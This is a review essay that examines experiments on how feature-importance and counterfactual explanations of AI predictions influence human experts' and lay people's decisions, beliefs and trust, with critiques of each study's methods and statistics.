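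The confidence ratings are slight evidence that the counsellors did not object firmly. Those who saw college education on the panel and overruled the model were about 0.06 points less confident than control counsellors who overruled it in similar cases, whereas someone who thinks she has caught an obvious mistake should be more confident. Those who kept the high rating were about 0.17 points more confident than control counsellors who did the same, perhaps because the panel gave them a reason for a rating that had puzzled them.

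The 2022 analysis looked at what happens when the panel agrees with counsellors. It identified seven attributes that seemed to drive their final ratings, such as age and the subsidy, and compared cases by how many of them were among the six on the panel. When at least four of the seven were shown, confidence was only 0.03 points higher than in the control group. When none were, it was 0.25 points lower. Wan and colleagues conclude that explanations matching a counsellor's own reasoning raise her confidence, which they call confirmation bias, but their regression suggests that most of the contrast came from lower confidence when the panel showed none of the seven. The counsellors had also seen the model's rating before giving their own, so the seven attributes partly reflect the model's reasoning.

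### What the researchers randomised

The researchers randomly assigned the panel to whole job centres because technical limitations prevented them from assigning it to individual counsellors. The counsellors in the two groups did not differ significantly in age, education, tenure or gender, but they did differ in how many candidates they saw per month. The attributes shown on the panel depended on the candidate and the model, and were not randomised.

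Accuracy in high-rated cases depends heavily on how many of those people stay unemployed. If graduates found work more easily near the three centres with the panel, more of the high ratings for graduates would be wrong there, even if the panel had no effect. Comparing graduates' cases with other cases at the same centres removes general differences between local job markets, but not a difference specific to graduates. The pandemic began during the experiment and could have created such a difference. Records from before October 2019 might help rule this out, but Wan and colleagues report no such check.

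The published standard error of 0.030 is also probably too small, because it seems to treat the 5,728 cases as independent, although the researchers assigned only six centres. There are 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even if the actual choice gave the largest effect of all 20, an effect that large in either direction would come up by chance at least one time in ten. The finding is plausible, but much less certain than the three asterisks marking its significance would normally indicate.

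In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study of college admissions, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) note that the most direct test of an algorithm's influence would be unethical, because it would deliberately show decision-makers less favourable scores for some people. Randomly leaving college education off the panel would be a milder intervention, and it would separate the effect of displaying the attribute from the effects of other differences between graduates and non-graduates.

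### Loan evaluators and fraud analysts

Explanations seem to have helped professionals in a different field setting. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports an experiment at a large Asian microloan company that varied how much information evaluators had about applicants and whether they saw the model's explanations. Evaluators who had both extensive information and explanations significantly reduced defaults compared with the model's decisions alone. Those who had only one of the two did not improve on the model.

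*The Power of Disagreement* describes a very similar loan experiment, so the two papers may not be independent evidence. Disagreement helped when the algorithm contradicted itself, because evaluators then disagreed at the right time. Evaluators also disagreed because they and the algorithm made decisions differently, but this did not improve the results. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), co-author Tian Lu said that showing the algorithm's rationale did not substantially increase disagreement but made overrides more selective.

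This suggests why the counsellors did worse. An inconsistency within the model's reasons is a sign that the particular prediction may be wrong, but a conflict with the counsellor's general view of graduates recurs across many graduates, so it does little to identify which ratings are mistaken.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews with one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation. No version significantly changed accuracy, though the estimates are imprecise enough to allow a moderate effect either way. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50 to 60%. The study took place in a controlled setting and did not look for conflicts with the analysts' beliefs, so it could have missed harm confined to one attribute.

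### Nine months without a test of lasting change

The employment experiment ran far longer than the investment game or the pricing task, but it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind permanently. Counsellors did not state their beliefs before or after, and those with the panel did not go back to working without it during the experiment.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what such a test would need to estimate. Their "skilling effect" compares people who have had help until now and lose it with people who have never had it:

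$$\lambda_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[Y_{it}(\text{help before }t,\text{ none at }t)-Y_{it}(\text{no help up to }t)\Bigr]$$

Y is the outcome of person i's decision at time t. Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating this with a design in which some people always have help, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different times. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

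In the employment experiment, each centre either had the panel throughout or never had it. If researchers had removed it from some centres in March, they could have checked whether counsellors there still treated graduates differently than counsellors in the control group did. That would measure any lasting change in how much weight the counsellors gave to a degree, which accuracy alone does not measure.

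The researchers could have looked for change over the nine months even without removing the panel. Counsellors who gradually accepted the model's assessment of graduates would have lowered fewer of their ratings in June than in October. The published regressions adjust for differences in overall accuracy between quarters, but they do not test whether the panel's effect grew or faded. The counsellors also got no feedback on their accuracy, so they could not learn from the experiment whether they or the model had been right about graduates.

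## Whether wording and format change what people conclude

The employment counsellors' panel listed attributes that had raised or lowered a candidate's risk score. A counsellor could read the list as a description of the model's calculation or as a list of causes of the outcome. The difference matters to anyone acting on the explanation, because changing an attribute helps only if it affects the outcome.

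Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether counterfactual explanations can push people towards the causal reading. These explanations state what change in the attributes would have changed the model's prediction. Tešić and Hahn did not test attribution scores such as those from LIME or SHAP.

### An office plant and a higher salary

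In the first experiment, 93 people from the UK and Ireland imagined that a friend called Tom wanted to earn more, and considered nine attributes. Two of these, an advanced degree and the sector Tom works in, could plausibly affect his salary. An office plant and a smart watch have no obvious connection with it, and a penthouse flat and expensive clothes are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other three were sleep, expensive haircuts and skiing trips.

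The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

- The control group (30 people) rated the attributes without hearing about any AI system.
- The prediction group (31) read that an AI system used these attributes and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year.
- The explanation group (32) read the same prediction, plus a counterfactual for each attribute. One stated that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

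For each attribute, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate whether they would expect employees with it to earn more, which measures belief in the attribute's predictive relevance. On another slider, they rated how strongly they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary, which measures belief in its causal effect. Someone thinking clearly would rate a penthouse high on the first slider and low on the second, and participants roughly did so.

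Hearing about the AI system and its prediction changed people's ratings of how predictive the attributes were, and adding the explanations made no significant further difference (p = 0.36). The recommendations, however, were about the same in the control and prediction groups (p = 0.74) and higher in the explanation group than in either (p < 0.001). The explanations therefore seem to have changed beliefs about causes without much changing beliefs about prediction.

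The increase came from the seven less plausible attributes. The groups' recommendations differed for these seven taken together, but not significantly for the degree or the sector, probably because the control group already rated those two highly.

However, a recommendation is an indirect measure of a causal belief. An office plant costs little, so someone who thinks it has a small chance of helping might still recommend it. Tešić and Hahn tried to prevent this by telling participants, for some attributes, to assume that Tom had the money and time. Participants may also have supposed that the researchers wanted them to use the sentence they had just read. That sentence was on the screen while they answered, so the experiment can't show whether the belief lasted.

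The researchers also wrote the explanations for the experiment rather than generating them from a real model. In these explanations, any one of the nine changes was enough to change the prediction, whether it involved an office plant or a master's degree. In a real salary model, such different attributes would rarely have the same effect.

We also can't assume a SHAP chart would have the same effect. A counterfactual describes a specific change, in the "if he had" language people use to talk about causes, whereas a SHAP value describes a distance from the average. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that changing an attribute with a large SHAP value does not always change the model's output. Suppose a model adds £4,000 to the predicted salary of anyone with more than ten years' experience. Someone with fifteen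 years can have a long bar for experience on the chart, though a sixteenth year would add nothing to the prediction.

### A note about correlation

In the second experiment, Tešić and Hahn tested whether a written note could prevent the causal reading. They divided 271 new participants into six groups of about 45, with and without a note for each of the original conditions. In the explanation condition, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations are also about those correlations. The prediction group's note left out the last point, and the control group's note was a general reminder that correlation does not imply causation.

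These are the main comparisons of how strongly people recommended the attributes:

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Explanation against prediction, both without the note | 0.02 |
| Explanation with the note against explanation without it | 0.01 |
| Explanation with the note against prediction without it | 0.63 |
| Explanation with the note against control with it | 0.002 |
| Prediction against control, both without the note | < 0.001 |

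The note lowered recommendations in the explanation group to about the level of the prediction group, but not to that of the control group, because this time the prediction alone had also raised them. (The article's text gives p = 0.02 for prediction against control, but the appendix appears to give that value for explanation against prediction.) Among people who saw only the prediction, the note made no significant difference. So it seems to have removed the added effect of the counterfactuals, but not the causal belief that people formed when they learned that an AI system used the attribute.

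The note did not significantly change how predictive people thought the attributes were. A good correction should preserve that belief, since a penthouse may really be a sign of a high salary. A warning that made people dismiss the model would have lowered both ratings.

The exact p-values deserve some caution. Tešić and Hahn describe the effect in the first experiment as relatively small, with an η² of 0.03. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the groups account for. For the test they used, the usual formula is

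$$\eta^2=\frac{H-k+1}{n-k}$$

Here H is the test statistic (27 for the recommendations), k is the number of groups (3) and n is the number of observations. Using the 93 participants as n gives 0.28, but using their 837 separate ratings gives 0.03, the published figure. The tests therefore seem to have treated nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. Because one person's ratings tend to be similar, this makes p-values too small. But everyone rated the same nine attributes, and the tests count the large differences between those attributes as noise, which makes p-values too large. It is hard to know which error is bigger.

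The note was also more forceful than most warnings in real software. Participants saw it on a page of its own and again before they answered the questions. It nearly told them which answer the researchers considered correct. A loan officer who sees a similar sentence once, in small print, may well ignore it.

### Reading bars as advice

Interviews also provide some evidence that people read importance bars causally. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed 32 lay people in the Vancouver area cards, each with a different kind of explanation, and asked which they would find useful. The tasks included estimating the price of their house and their risk of diabetes.

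All participants found the importance scores easy to understand. Some used them to decide what to change, usually when the task was to improve the predicted outcome. One saw that body weight had a longer bar than exercise and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym. Another would "just focus on blood sugar" because calorie intake appeared to add less risk, although diet affects blood sugar.

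The first participant's plan shows why even an accurate bar can be poor advice. Suppose that regular exercise lowers the risk of diabetes by 1 percentage point directly. It also takes off 5 kilograms, and each kilogram lost lowers the risk by another point. A model that uses both exercise and weight relies on exercise only for the direct 1 point and on weight for the other 5. Someone who reads the bars as advice will conclude that exercise hardly helps, but taking it up would lower the risk by 6 points.

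The same participant also looked at a line chart in which a small increase in exercise changed the predicted risk a lot, and thought this would help in deciding what to focus on. So the format influenced which attribute seemed worth changing, and in both cases the participant assumed that the model's output showed what would happen in real life. Jin and colleagues had filled the cards with placeholder content, so the two charts did not have to agree.

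These remarks express beliefs about attributes, but they can't show that the bars created those beliefs. Most people already think, correctly, that body weight affects diabetes, so the bar may only have changed the participant's priorities. The researchers do not report how many people made causal readings, and they had no comparison group without bars.

Jin and colleagues recommend warning users that changing an important attribute may not change the outcome, but they did not test such a warning. Tešić and Hahn's note is similar, but its effect on readers of bar charts is unknown. The effect might be harder to achieve with those readers, because many participants look at importance scores precisely to find out what they can change. Participants also used counterfactual examples this way, and regarded them as the most direct guide to action for questions about improving a house price or a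 diabetes risk. These examples are close to the explanations that led Tešić and Hahn's participants to recommend office plants.

### Explaining the difference from the reader's own choice

An explanation can also address what the reader probably believes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, by Buçinca and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 628 online participants chose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional people. One fictional person, Natalie, was 62 and not very active, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and liked indoor group activities.

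The AI suggests pilates for Natalie. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for it: its intensity suits her, it serves her goals, and people usually do it indoors in groups. The contrastive explanation compares pilates with resistance training, which many people would choose: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does much more for flexibility.

To find the relevant differences, Buçinca and colleagues built a linear model from an expert's choices and another from lay people's choices. The lay model predicted the likely human answer, and the expert model supplied the weights for comparing it with the AI's suggestion. For each attribute k, such as flexibility, they calculated

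$$\Delta_k=w_k\bigl[g_k(\text{AI's choice})-g_k(\text{likely human choice})\bigr]$$

Here g_k measures how well an exercise suits the person on attribute k, and w_k is the attribute's weight in the expert model. If Δ_k is zero, the two exercises are equally good on that attribute, and the explanation leaves it out. The calculation closely resembles a SHAP value for a linear model, except that it compares the AI's choice with a probable mistake instead of the average. A language model turned these numbers into prose, and participants never saw the numbers themselves.

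Participants chose exercises for five people unaided, then for fourteen with help, then for five more unaided. One group had no help at any point, and another saw ordinary explanations. A third saw the contrast with the predicted human choice. In a fourth, the AI's suggestion was compared with an exercise picked at random. The last group chose first, and then saw the AI's suggestion compared with their own choice. These are the percentages they got right in the final stage, adjusted for how well they had done at the start:

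| Help in the middle stage | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice did significantly better than those who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The gain was modest, at 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. But Gajos and Mamykina had found no learning when people saw a recommendation and an explanation together, so any gain from changing the explanation's content is notable.

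Participants who saw the contrast after making their own choice did not do significantly better than those who saw ordinary explanations. This does not show that timing matters, because the two kinds of contrast did not differ significantly from each other. The formats also differed in more than timing, because when a participant's own choice matched the AI's, there was nothing to contrast and the software showed an ordinary explanation.

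It is also unclear how much the improvement depends on anticipating a misconception. People learned somewhat less from the contrast with a random exercise than from the contrast with a predicted one, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09). Perhaps comparing any two reasonable exercises helps. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a random choice would be a worse comparison in medicine, where most treatments would be obviously wrong for a given patient.

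The comparisons with the group without AI help are less reliable because the researchers excluded people with AI help who scored below 20%, but don't describe a similar rule for that group. This would make the help look more effective than it was. The exclusion should matter less for comparisons between the kinds of explanation, where the same rule applied to everyone.

This experiment measured learning, so it doesn't show whether people changed their beliefs about which attributes matter. A participant might have cared about Natalie's flexibility all along and only learned that pilates improves it. To check whether people also changed how they weighted the attributes, the researchers could fit their linear model to each group's choices before and after the help and see whether the weights moved towards the expert's. The final stage came straight after the help, so the study can't show how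 long the learning lasts.

The predicted contrast did not make people more resistant to bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw ordinary explanations or the predicted contrast. In these cases, the researchers had made the AI suggest the exercise that lay people were most likely to choose by mistake, and the contrast compared it with something even worse.

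### Highlighting, bars and text

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, by Spillner and colleagues (2025), compares formats for showing importance scores, whereas the experiments so far changed the content of an explanation. Participants read the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each would drop out. After each prediction, they saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Of the 283 people in the analysis, some saw no explanation, and the others saw the important entries highlighted in the table, a bar chart of importance scores, or a text that described the scores.

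People spent little time on this information. The median time for the final choice was 5.9 seconds, and in 44.8% of cases people took less than 5 seconds. In one of the explanations, the researchers had hidden an instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed a standard attention check, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction.

This doesn't mean they were careless. They had little reason to read on in the case with the hidden instruction, because it was the easiest of the set and the AI always agreed with their first choice. Final choices made in under 2 seconds were correct slightly more often than those that took over 20 seconds, presumably because people chose faster in easy cases. Across all cases, they spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

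When the AI disagreed, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by an estimated 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9. Spillner and colleagues describe these odds ratios as how many times as likely people were to switch, which exaggerates the difference. In the baseline case of their statistical model, about 36% of people switch without an explanation and about 74% switch with a bar chart, which is twice as likely. The bar chart estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 20.7, which corresponds to anything from 40% to 92% of people switching.

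A more serious problem with comparing the formats is that the researchers collected the data in two rounds, with highlighting and no explanation in the first, and bars and text in the second. Only the second round used a real model and SHAP. In the first, the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance and then calculated importance scores to fit them. The formats with large differences between them therefore also came with different AI systems, whose suggestions may have differed from participants' judgments for different students.

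Comparisons within a round avoid this problem but show much less. In the first round, highlighting nearly doubled the time people took over the final choice but did not significantly change how often they switched. In the second, people took somewhat longer with text than with bars, and text had a somewhat larger estimated effect on switching, but the intervals overlap so much that either format could be more persuasive.

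Familiarity with AI may matter more than the choice between bars and text. Text had much less effect on people who had experience with AI, whose odds of switching were about 1.8 times as high as with no explanation. Given text explanations, people without that experience switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

All of these results are about whether participants took the advice. The researchers did not ask them which attributes they thought predict dropping out. Someone who switched after seeing a long bar for unpaid tuition fees may have decided that debt matters more than they had thought, or may have glanced at the chart and concluded that the system seemed reliable.

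### Three ways to draw SHAP values

Collaris and colleagues tested whether people can read such charts correctly in the first place. They compared three common ways to draw the SHAP values behind a predicted house price:

- A bar chart gives each attribute a bar to the left or right of zero.
- A waterfall plot starts at the average price and places each bar where the previous one ended. If the average is 300,000 dollars, the number of rooms might take the price up to 340,000 and the crime rate bring it back down to 315,000.
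- A force plot puts all the bars in one row, with those that raise the price pushing against those that lower it until they meet at the prediction.

The waterfall and force plots are meant to show clearly that the SHAP values add up to the prediction. The researchers expected this to help people, especially those with more experience of charts or AI. They ran two experiments with 546 participants to test whether people could tell how much an attribute contributed, in which direction, and how the contributions added up. In the first experiment, each person answered questions about two houses in Boston, each house shown with a different chart.

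People did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even though some questions were about the property that waterfall plots emphasise. They seemed to do worse with force plots. Participants' skills and experience made no difference to these results. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend the bar chart because it is simpler. They designed the first experiment to detect medium-sized differences between charts, so one chart could still have a small advantage.

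This quiz measured how well participants understood the chart, not what they believed about houses. A participant could correctly answer that the crime rate took 25,000 dollars off the predicted price and still wrongly believe that the price would rise by 25,000 dollars if crime fell to the average. The model also uses attributes such as the tax rate and the number of pupils per teacher, which may be linked to crime in ways that a bar does not show.

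A quiz also makes people study the chart. The participants who predicted student dropout were not quizzed on their charts, and they typically made their final choice within six seconds. A waterfall plot that people can read correctly in a quiz may not help someone who only glances at it very much.

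## What people must already know to spot a model's error

Someone who correctly reads a chart of SHAP values knows how the model reached its prediction, but not whether the prediction is right. To judge that, she has to compare the model with what she already knows about the subject. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that the explanation cannot supply this knowledge.

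### Why the scores cannot reveal an error by themselves

Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish three things that a person might understand:

- f is how the outcome really depends on the attributes (for example, who earns more than $50,000 a year).
- g is how the model's output depends on the attributes.
- z marks the cases where the two differ, which are the model's errors.

For a row x of the table,

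$$z(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)\neq g(x)\\ 0 & \text{if } f(x)=g(x)\end{cases}$$

A person has her own version of each, which may be wrong. Forward simulation, for instance, tests her version of g. The argument then goes as follows:

1. LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from g, not from real outcomes.
2. The scores would therefore be the same if f were different. Suppose that two towns use the same income model. Education largely determines income in one town, and age does in the other. A 24-year-old with a master's degree gets the same prediction and the same scores in both, although the prediction is wrong in one of them.
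3. A reader who knows nothing about incomes cannot tell from the screen which town she is in. The prediction is still useful to her, because the model learned from real incomes, but the scores give her no reason to depart from it.
4. To find the error, she needs a version of f that comes from somewhere else.

Chen, Feng and colleagues give the example of an alien who can't understand human language. From an explanation, the alien can learn that the word "basketball" leads a model to classify an article as sports, but not whether the word should have that effect.

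Tasks such as naming the object in a photo are at the other extreme, because people already know the right answer and can spot an error without an explanation. Loan and income predictions fall in between. People don't know a stranger's salary, but most have some idea of what salaries depend on. An explanation can help them use this knowledge to judge whether the model should use an attribute at all, and whether that attribute moves the prediction in the right direction.

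The argument overlooks that scores can help even a reader with no knowledge of the subject. If the model shows only a yes or a no, she can see from SHAP values that nearly cancel out that the prediction was a close call, and close calls are usually wrong more often. She should still follow the prediction, since it is more likely to be right than the opposite answer, but she would know which cases to send for a second opinion.

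Knowledge of the subject also doesn't help if the reader misunderstands the scores. In *Explanation Navigator*, four participants thought the size and sign of an attribute's contribution showed which way to change that attribute, but they don't. A reader who has sound beliefs about income but misunderstands the scores will find errors that don't exist and miss some that do.

### Two readers, one set of scores

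A made-up example shows how much spotting a model's error depends on the reader. E is +1 for a master's degree and −1 for schooling that ended at middle school, and A is +1 for someone in their late forties and −1 for someone in their mid-twenties. Suppose that people earn more than $50,000 when 3E + A is above zero, but the model predicts this when E + 3A is above zero. The model has swapped the weights of education and age.

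| | Real total | Model's total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's, aged 24 | +2 | −2 | Wrong |
| Middle school, aged 48 | −2 | +2 | Wrong |
| Master's, aged 48 | +4 | +4 | Right |
| Middle school, aged 24 | −4 | −4 | Right |

If the four kinds of people are equally common, the average total is zero and the SHAP values are the two terms of the model's sum. For the 24-year-old graduate, the screen shows +1 for education, −3 for age, and a prediction of less than $50,000.

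Ruth correctly believes that education counts three times as much as age. She thinks education should add 3 and age should subtract only 1, so she rejects the prediction. Paul believes that age counts three times as much as education, and he accepts the prediction because the scores match what he expected. If someone replaced the model with one that had the right weights, Paul would see +3 and −1 and reject a correct prediction just as confidently.

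Ruth would have disagreed with the prediction even without the scores, but she can use them to see why her judgment differs from the model's. A real model would have more attributes, and might have predicted a low income because this graduate works ten hours a week. In that case, Ruth should probably accept the prediction. Here, the scores show that the prediction differs from hers only because the model gives age more weight than she does.

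But Ruth can also make a mistake. The 48-year-old graduate has an age score of +3, and Ruth will think it is three times too large, but the prediction is right. An odd score is evidence of a flaw in the model, but she has to redo the sum to find out whether the flaw changes this prediction.

She can also miss the error if the scores change how she weighs the features. If her weights move halfway to the model's, she gives education and age a weight of 2 each, her total for the young graduate is zero, and she has no view on the prediction. If they move about a quarter of the way, roughly what Bauer and colleagues estimated for estate agents, her total is +1, and she still rejects the prediction, but by half the margin.

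### An experiment with age and education

Chen, Feng and colleagues tested part of their argument on 242 people from Prolific, who judged whether eight people earned more than $50,000. Each profile described either someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or someone aged 46 to 49 who had left education after middle school. Participants saw a prediction and one attribute presented as the key to it. The researchers invented the predictions and the key attributes so that they could combine them freely.

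Before the task, 136 of the participants answered questions about how education and age relate to income, which of the two is more indicative, and how sure they were. Seventy of them thought that income rises with both and that education matters more. These are the percentages of predictions that those 70 agreed with:

| The prediction fits the person's | Attribute highlighted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
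| Education | Education | 90.7 |
| Education | Age | 83.6 |
| Age | Age | 25.0 |
| Age | Education | 22.1 |

The first two rows have the same predictions, so the 7-point gap comes from the explanation (p = 0.017). In the second row, participants read that a young graduate earned a lot because of her age, which makes little sense to someone who thinks income rises with age. The last two rows also share their predictions, but there the explanation made a difference of only 3 points, which the researchers did not test. "She earns little because she is young" is a coherent reason, but it persuaded hardly anyone who thought education matters more. The most important factor was whether the prediction matched the answer participants would have given anyway.

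For the other 106 participants, the researchers renamed education and age "feature A" and "feature B" and gave their values as numbers between 0 and 1, so that people had no beliefs to draw on. This group agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% among all 136 who saw the real names. The appendix lists agreement for each type of profile, and its figures for the anonymous group average about 45%, which would reverse the result. The appendix is probably wrong, because 70.6% matches a whole number of decisions (599 of 848), while most of the appendix percentages don't match any whole number of people out of 106.

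The comparison also depends on the choice of predictions. Half of the predictions contradicted the belief that education matters more, so people who held that belief were bound to agree only about half the time. If every prediction had fitted their belief, they would presumably have agreed about 90% of the time, more than the anonymous group. The experiment therefore shows that people without beliefs tend to follow the model, but not that they always follow it more than others do. It measured agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show whether beliefs helped anyone find a real error.

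At the end, participants answered the question "Which feature do you think is more important after the study?" Comparing these final answers with their earlier answers about which attribute is more indicative of income could have shown whether the explanations changed anyone's mind. Chen, Feng and colleagues do not report the final answers. They would be hard to interpret anyway, because the explanations highlighted each attribute four times and did not consistently favour either.

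### Looking for evidence against the model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used real explanations. Half predicted incomes from nine attributes in US census data, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Most had a graduate degree and experience with machine learning. Each participant made 16 decisions alone and then the same 16 with a model's help. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong on six.

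In half of the aided decisions about income, participants saw a bar chart of LIME scores. In the other half, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the model's prediction and the actual income for each.

Chen, Liao and colleagues identify three ways participants came to overrule the model. Some had a firm answer of their own, like the participant who knew that truck drivers are often well paid and ignored the prediction. Others found a fault in the explanation, such as an attribute with too much weight. Only a few noticed signs that the model was unreliable, such as bars of similar total length on both sides.

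In the second route, participants who searched an explanation for evidence against the prediction sometimes changed their own view of an attribute. Chen, Liao and colleagues mention this in one sentence and do not report how often it happened or whether the new view was better.

Participants also sometimes accepted an explanation by changing how they saw the case. One read a biography full of medical terms that the model had attributed to a professor, realised that there are professors of medicine, and accepted both the prediction and the highlighted words. On the income task, several participants who saw the occupation "engineer" imagined a particular kind of engineer and judged the bar with that person in mind. Filling in missing details is a sensible way to read a sparse record, but an imaginative reader can use it to justify almost any score.

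Finding fault with an explanation could also lead people away from a correct answer. In 48 of the income decisions with LIME bars, the model's prediction and the participant's first answer were both right. In four of these, the participant switched to the wrong answer, mostly after objecting to a detail of the explanation. One complained that the weight on occupation was too low, which few people can judge precisely.

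More often, participants who had been right on their own switched to the model's wrong answer after seeing LIME bars. This happened in eight income decisions. In five of them, the participant admitted to having only a weak view of the case. In the other three, the explanation seemed reasonable, but the participant had looked at only some of the attributes.

Participants' accuracy on incomes was about 61% both without help and with LIME bars, and 71% when they saw similar people. The framework suggests this is because the similar people's real incomes give information about f, and comparing those incomes with the model's predictions gives information about z, whereas an importance score contains neither kind of information. In 13 income decisions, the model had been wrong about both similar people. It was also wrong about the new person in all 13, and participants answered 11 correctly. These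 are small numbers from specially chosen cases, but participants did not need strong beliefs about any attribute to use this evidence.

### When the reasons change and the predictions do not

If people judge a model by whether its explanations match their own reasoning, their trust should change when the explanations change, even if the predictions stay the same. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested this in two experiments on loans, with 806 online workers in total, and one on poisonous mushrooms, with 361. For each of 30 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction and the two attributes that contributed most to it according to SHAP, and then gave a final answer. After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update to the model. Everyone in an experiment still saw the same predictions, but the new explanations resembled the old ones completely,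 partly or hardly at all, depending on the group.

In a pilot study, 184 people rated the loan amount, the applicant's income and the credit score as the most relevant attributes for predicting default, and the month of the loan, the applicant's state and the month of the oldest credit account as the least relevant. One loan experiment began with explanations that used the irrelevant attributes, and the update introduced the relevant ones. The other experiment did the reverse.

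Participants whose explanations became almost entirely sensible reported 0.27 standard deviations more trust in the model than those whose explanations stayed the same. Participants whose explanations became strange reported 0.20 standard deviations less, though both estimates are just compatible with no effect. The effects on satisfaction were larger and clearer, at +0.38 and −0.39. When the predictions were about mushrooms, which most people have no firm beliefs about, neither trust nor satisfaction changed reliably. No experiment showed a reliable change in how often participants' final answers matched the model's predictions.

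So people can like a model less because of the reasons behind its predictions and still follow it just as often. Perhaps they thought the predictions were good regardless of the reasons, or perhaps their own first answers mattered more.

Participants may have been right to trust the model less, even though its predictions were no worse. A model that relies on the month of a loan may well fail on next year's loans. But the pilot respondents could also be wrong about which attributes matter, since an applicant's state might predict default by reflecting local unemployment. Wang and Yin warn that people may lose trust in a model because it has found a real pattern they did not know about. Their results suggest that people rarely interpret a strange explanation as a discovery. Wang and Yin did not ask participants at the end which attributes they considered relevant, so a few may have changed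 their minds unnoticed.

### When changing one's mind is the right response

A surprising score may come from a faulty model or from a real pattern, and the reader needs outside evidence to tell which. The best evidence is how past cases turned out when she and the model disagreed, because with a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them was right each time.

The model's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for its accuracy on the cases where it and the person disagree. Suppose that Ruth and a model agree on 900 of 1,000 past cases and are right in 855 of them. In the other 100, the model is right 30 times and Ruth is right 70 times. Ruth's overall accuracy is 92.5%, so the model's 88.5% is not a reason for her to defer to it. If the model had instead been right in 80 of the 100, she would have good reason to reconsider what she believes about age. Chen, Feng and colleagues similarly propose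 that explanations include how often the model is right when a given attribute is important to its prediction.

Even the model that does best in this comparison may be a poor guide to which attribute matters. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses datasets that include credit and diabetes records to argue that accurate models of different types give different feature attributions. Salih and colleagues' heart attack models differed in the same way. A reader has more reason to revise her view of an attribute if several accurate models of different types give it a similar score.

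It also matters why an attribute has a high score. Chen, Feng and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews partly by the word "Chicago". The word helps the model partly because people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. Someone who learns this from the explanation has learned something that may hold for other reviews. The word also helps because all the fake reviews in the data were about hotels in Chicago, and anyone who concludes that the word itself is suspicious will do badly with reviews of Boston hotels.

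In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), one user of a diabetes calculator saw the predicted risk go up as weight went down, and another saw that smoking had no effect. Both said that this reduced their trust. The second user was right not to conclude that smoking is harmless, because it is an established risk factor for type 2 diabetes and the model may have relied on correlated columns instead. The link between lower weight and higher risk could be a quirk of the model, but it could also be real, since untreated diabetes can cause weight loss. If it is real, the first user should accept that low weight sometimes predicts diabetes but not expect weight gain to prevent it.

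People do not seem to look for such evidence unprompted. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants who compared explanations of loan decisions often preferred the ones that cited income or employment, because they already believed these factors matter. This preference is harmless when the beliefs are sound, but it would lead Paul to choose the worse model.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much a perfectly rational decision-maker could gain from an explanation beyond the information that people's own decisions already reflect. In the case it analyses, the attributes contained a good deal of information that people's decisions did not reflect, but the explanations on their own contained little. This fits the argument that scores calculated from g add little about f.

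*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a way to improve the explanation itself. In an online experiment, some participants saw ordinary SHAP values, while others also saw a second set of values designed to show the useful information in a prediction that people tend to miss. Participants who saw both improved more on their unaided decisions than those who saw SHAP alone or no explanation. Identifying what people miss requires the real outcomes as well as people's decisions, so the second set draws on f in a way that ordinary SHAP values do not. The improved performance does not show whether anyone changed their view of an attribute.

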